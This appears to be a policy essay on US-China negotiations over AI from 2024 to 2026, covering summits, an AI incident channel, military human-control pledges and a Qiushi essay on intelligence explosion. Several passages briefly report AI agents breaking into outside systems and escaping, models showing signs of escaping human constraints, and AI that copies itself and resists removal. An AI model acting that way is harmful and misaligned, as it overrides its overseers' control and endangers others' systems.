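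Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Amodei's plan would require Beijing to accept something close to that, because he considers a Chinese lead a grave danger but thinks an American lead makes a slowdown possible. Dropping the chip controls would shrink the American lead and might not win China's trust. Keeping them preserves the lead but gives Beijing reason to suspect that the United States wants a slowdown only to stay ahead.

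## What the two governments have been willing to negotiate

Amodei's plan leaves agreements with China until last, but Washington and Beijing had agreed to official talks on AI four months before he published it. What each government accepts or refuses in such talks should depend partly on whether it thinks the first AGI will decide the whole competition.

### What each view predicts

A government that expects whoever builds AGI first to win everything should refuse any limit on how capable its models may become, because the limit could make it lose the race. It can still accept a hotline or a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, because neither slows its laboratories and it has as much to lose from an accidental war as anyone.

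A government that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy might readily accept a limit on frontier models, since weaker ones are good enough for most factories and hospitals. It might also see no point in a limit, because superintelligence seems remote and the country proposing the limit already restricts its supply of chips. Either response would fit that aim, so Beijing's reasons are more informative than whether it agrees. Its answer also means little until somebody proposes a specific limit.

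### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Americans sent the National Security Council's senior director for technology (then Tarun Chhabra) and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, while the Chinese delegation came under the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. So American technology officials were talking to Chinese diplomats whose main job was managing relations with the United States. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions.

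That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, not the use of AI in the warning systems and intelligence analysis that a president would rely on to make it. Neither country was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine, so the promise required them to give up very little. People who believe in a single AI race could accept this safeguard, as could people who think AI is no more important than the internet.

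The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for about two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap "remarkable", given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved frontier systems.

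### Two plans in one week

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. The date of the conference was already fixed and Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so the Chinese plan was not a hurried reply to the American one.

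The Chinese plan gives the United Nations a central role. It calls for more open-source sharing, common technical standards, and help with computing infrastructure and training in developing countries. On safety, it proposes testing AI systems and sharing information about threats, but it does not propose a ceiling on what models can do.

These proposals suit a country that wants its technology used widely. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia is more likely to adopt Chinese models if they meet an international standard, and China gains influence if the body that writes the standard is based in Shanghai. The proposals are also useful to poorer countries that have little say in American policy. At the same conference a year later, Xi again called for shared rules and standards, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Tanner,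 Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN's forum on AI was also making progress that summer.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI. The Chinese government confirmed the agreement (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). On the day Trump arrived, Singer argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that earlier dialogues had failed but this one could be different.

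American officials gave the press some details beyond the agreement to talk. Trump said he had discussed "standard" guardrails with Xi, but Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed Standard AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* objects that no standard guardrails exist. The AI Track's *Trump and Xi Discuss AI Guardrails as Nvidia Chip Exports Remain Unclear* reports that Bessent spoke of a protocol for best practices, including ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. When a reporter asked whether the risks included biological, nuclear and cyber threats, Trump nodded and said, "Could be, yeah."

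American media reported that the leaders were due to discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. The Wire China noted that neither government had officially confirmed the list. Both governments want to keep AI away from terrorists, but agreeing on how to do it may be harder than that shared aim suggests. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a strict rule would disadvantage China more than the United States.

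### Washington, September 2026

Both governments took a position on slowing AI development before Xi's state visit to Washington. Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal, and Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic at the summit but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

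The summit produced the clearest agreement so far. The governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These two commitments appear in almost the same words in the Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and in the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to Xinhua, the two militaries would separately conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

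The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them the AI Dialogue. Trump prefers "SI" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In his administration's documents, the term covers AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. The name therefore does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people, or that either expects them soon.

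According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters after the talks that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed the country led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, well above most estimates. By Amodei's reasoning, a lead that long would leave room for a long slowdown, but Trump treated it as a reason to keep going and to share less, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

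Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control. He also said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. The second remark was almost certainly a complaint about export controls. Beijing was therefore asking for safety cooperation together with easier access to technology, and Trump was willing to agree only to some safety cooperation.

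### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days after the speech, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented American chips.

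At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But he also said on Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation and would work on it together. Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

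Trump's statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by an international body, which could outvote the United States, but not to an arrangement with Xi, which needs his consent. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump but reports that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference.

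Bessent told the television channel CNBC the same day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

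If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. Its meaning depends on the words "major" and "involved". If an officer orders a thousand drones into an area and they choose their own targets, a human is involved in launching the operation, but nobody approves the individual strikes. An agreement that allowed this would do little about the autonomous weapons that worry people most.

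The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Outsiders have much less reason to rely on a promise that only one government has described than on the September outcomes. The promise may still have been made, since Xi's general phrase about human control could include military decisions, and leaders sometimes agree in private on things that one side prefers not to publish.

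| Item | Main public source | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, September | How often officials will meet, and who will lead them |
| AI incident channel | Both governments, September | What counts as an incident, and who must report it |
| Military crisis memorandum | Chinese list of outcomes, September | The text, and whether it will mention AI |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump to reporters, November | Almost everything |
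| Humans involved in major military action | Bessent on CNBC, November | Definitions, and whether Beijing agrees |

It is also unclear what happened to the exchange due in November. The Korea Times took the White House's wording to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that reading is correct, the exchange was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered farm exports and Iran, which left little time to compare ways of testing models.

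### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most practical result of the three summits, but the governments have agreed to it only in principle. What it would cover and how it would work remain unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It would be most useful when an AI system causes damage abroad and the victim can't tell whether a government ordered the attack. For example, if the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into outside computer systems had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have suspected American military hackers, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation.

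That explanation would probably have to start with OpenAI, which would know about the incident before the White House did. It would also have to reveal something about what the agents could do and how they escaped, which a government in a race would want to hide. Beijing would then have to believe it, even though Washington could make the same phone call to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident.

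Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends modelling AI talks on a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something useful from them. The maritime talks have lasted a long time, but even established channels can fail in the kind of crisis they exist for. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

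### The December G20 meeting

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that American officials had cut back the summit's agenda and described it as a backdrop for this meeting.

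Tariffs may take up much of the meeting, because the two leaders still have to settle cuts covering $30 billion of trade in each direction and their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. A definition of the guardrails, or a Chinese statement confirming Bessent's account of military AI, would be real progress on AI.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The November 2026 essay that warned of an intelligence explosion appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, under the title "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It also described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

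The party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, which regularly prints Xi's speeches, and officials read it to keep up with the party's thinking. This gives the essay far more weight than an academic article or an editorial in *Global Times*. But *Qiushi* also prints pieces by scholars and ministries, and unlike a Politburo readout or a State Council plan, an essay there doesn't give anyone instructions.

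Other events that autumn could support the view that policy is changing. China's planning agency promised AI safety standards, and the commerce ministry cited human control as one reason for its draft export rules. Xi raised human control with Trump in both September and November. If the leadership now fears an intelligence explosion, the prediction that it will be indifferent to limits because superintelligence seems remote no longer holds.

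The worry is older than the essay, however. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed the risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. The essay put this idea in a much more senior publication. It also had a diplomatic use, since a danger to all of humanity strengthens China's case for international rules that it would help write.

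Most likely, the party now permits, and perhaps encourages, serious discussion of extinction risk but has not decided what to do about it. If the essay were already policy, self-improving AI would be an obvious first target for regulation, yet Zhipu was advertising plans for a "fully self-training" model that same month. The same warning in a speech by Xi, or a rule requiring companies to get permission before automating their own research, would be stronger evidence of a change.

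### How the predictions compare with the record

It is hard to tell from American concessions which view an administration holds. Washington has refused to slow down but has accepted a hotline and, by Bessent's account, a military safeguard. This fits the single-race view, but a government that cared only about market share would probably have done the same, because slower progress would give its companies less to sell and a hotline does not hurt their business. Biden's officials, among whom the idea of a race to AGI had more influence, reached a similar kind of agreement in Lima.

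China has not asked for a cap on capability either. Its proposals concern human control, misuse, common standards and access for poorer countries, which fits a government that sees little need for a cap. Still, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials have expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Beijing's response to Amodei also fits the prediction that it would see American limits as containment.

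Relative position could explain some of this without any theory of AGI. A leader usually has less interest in limits than a follower. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union proposed banning them while secretly building its own. A Chinese call for restraint would therefore be weak evidence that China didn't want AGI. But a follower may refuse a limit that would keep it in second place. In Shenzhen, China joined the United States and Russia in promising dialogue on nuclear risks, yet Global Times called three-way negotiations unfair because China's arsenal is so much smaller. Beijing could make the same objection to a cap on AI.

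Trade bargaining explains the timing and warmth of the summits better than it explains their AI agreements. China wants to stop further export controls, and Xi sees Trump as a restraint on harsher officials. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump wanted farm sales, and said before the trip that he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". The Next Web describes chips and rare earths as part of the same negotiation. An AI dialogue is an easy way to keep the wider negotiations friendly. But if AI had only been a means to a trade deal, the governments could have announced a dialogue without also promising an incident channel that one of them might someday have to use.

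Mistrust affects how each government interprets the other's offers. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, which is close to what Bessent has said openly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts begin by exchanging information, with limits on dangerous models to follow once some trust has developed. It would keep export controls out of these talks. That might protect the experts from trade disputes, but Beijing cares most about export controls and has little reason to set them aside.

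A limit on training would also be hard to check. Each government would need to know where the other's large clusters are and what they are running, while a hotline needs no inspectors. So even two governments that both feared AI would start with hotlines. But a government held back only by the difficulty of verification would say it would slow down if it could confirm that its rival had too. Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause comes close to this argument. Trump's reason for not slowing down was that America is ahead, and better inspections would not change that.

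Domestic politics best explains Trump's shift between September and November. In that time, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, voters in both parties turned against unlimited data centre construction, and growing technology outages led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. He began talking about joint guardrails but still said that whoever wins AI wins, so his view of the race had apparently not changed. The same pressures make any agreement fragile. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to.

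A proposal from the Center for American Progress would test both governments' views more directly. It suggests that they define in advance what would count as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, serious enough to make them slow down, such as an AI that can copy itself onto outside computers and resist removal. Neither side would have to slow down today. But a government that wanted to reach AGI first whatever the risk would resist agreeing to a definition, while one that cared mostly about using AI in factories and hospitals would lose little by accepting it, as long as the same definition applied to both.
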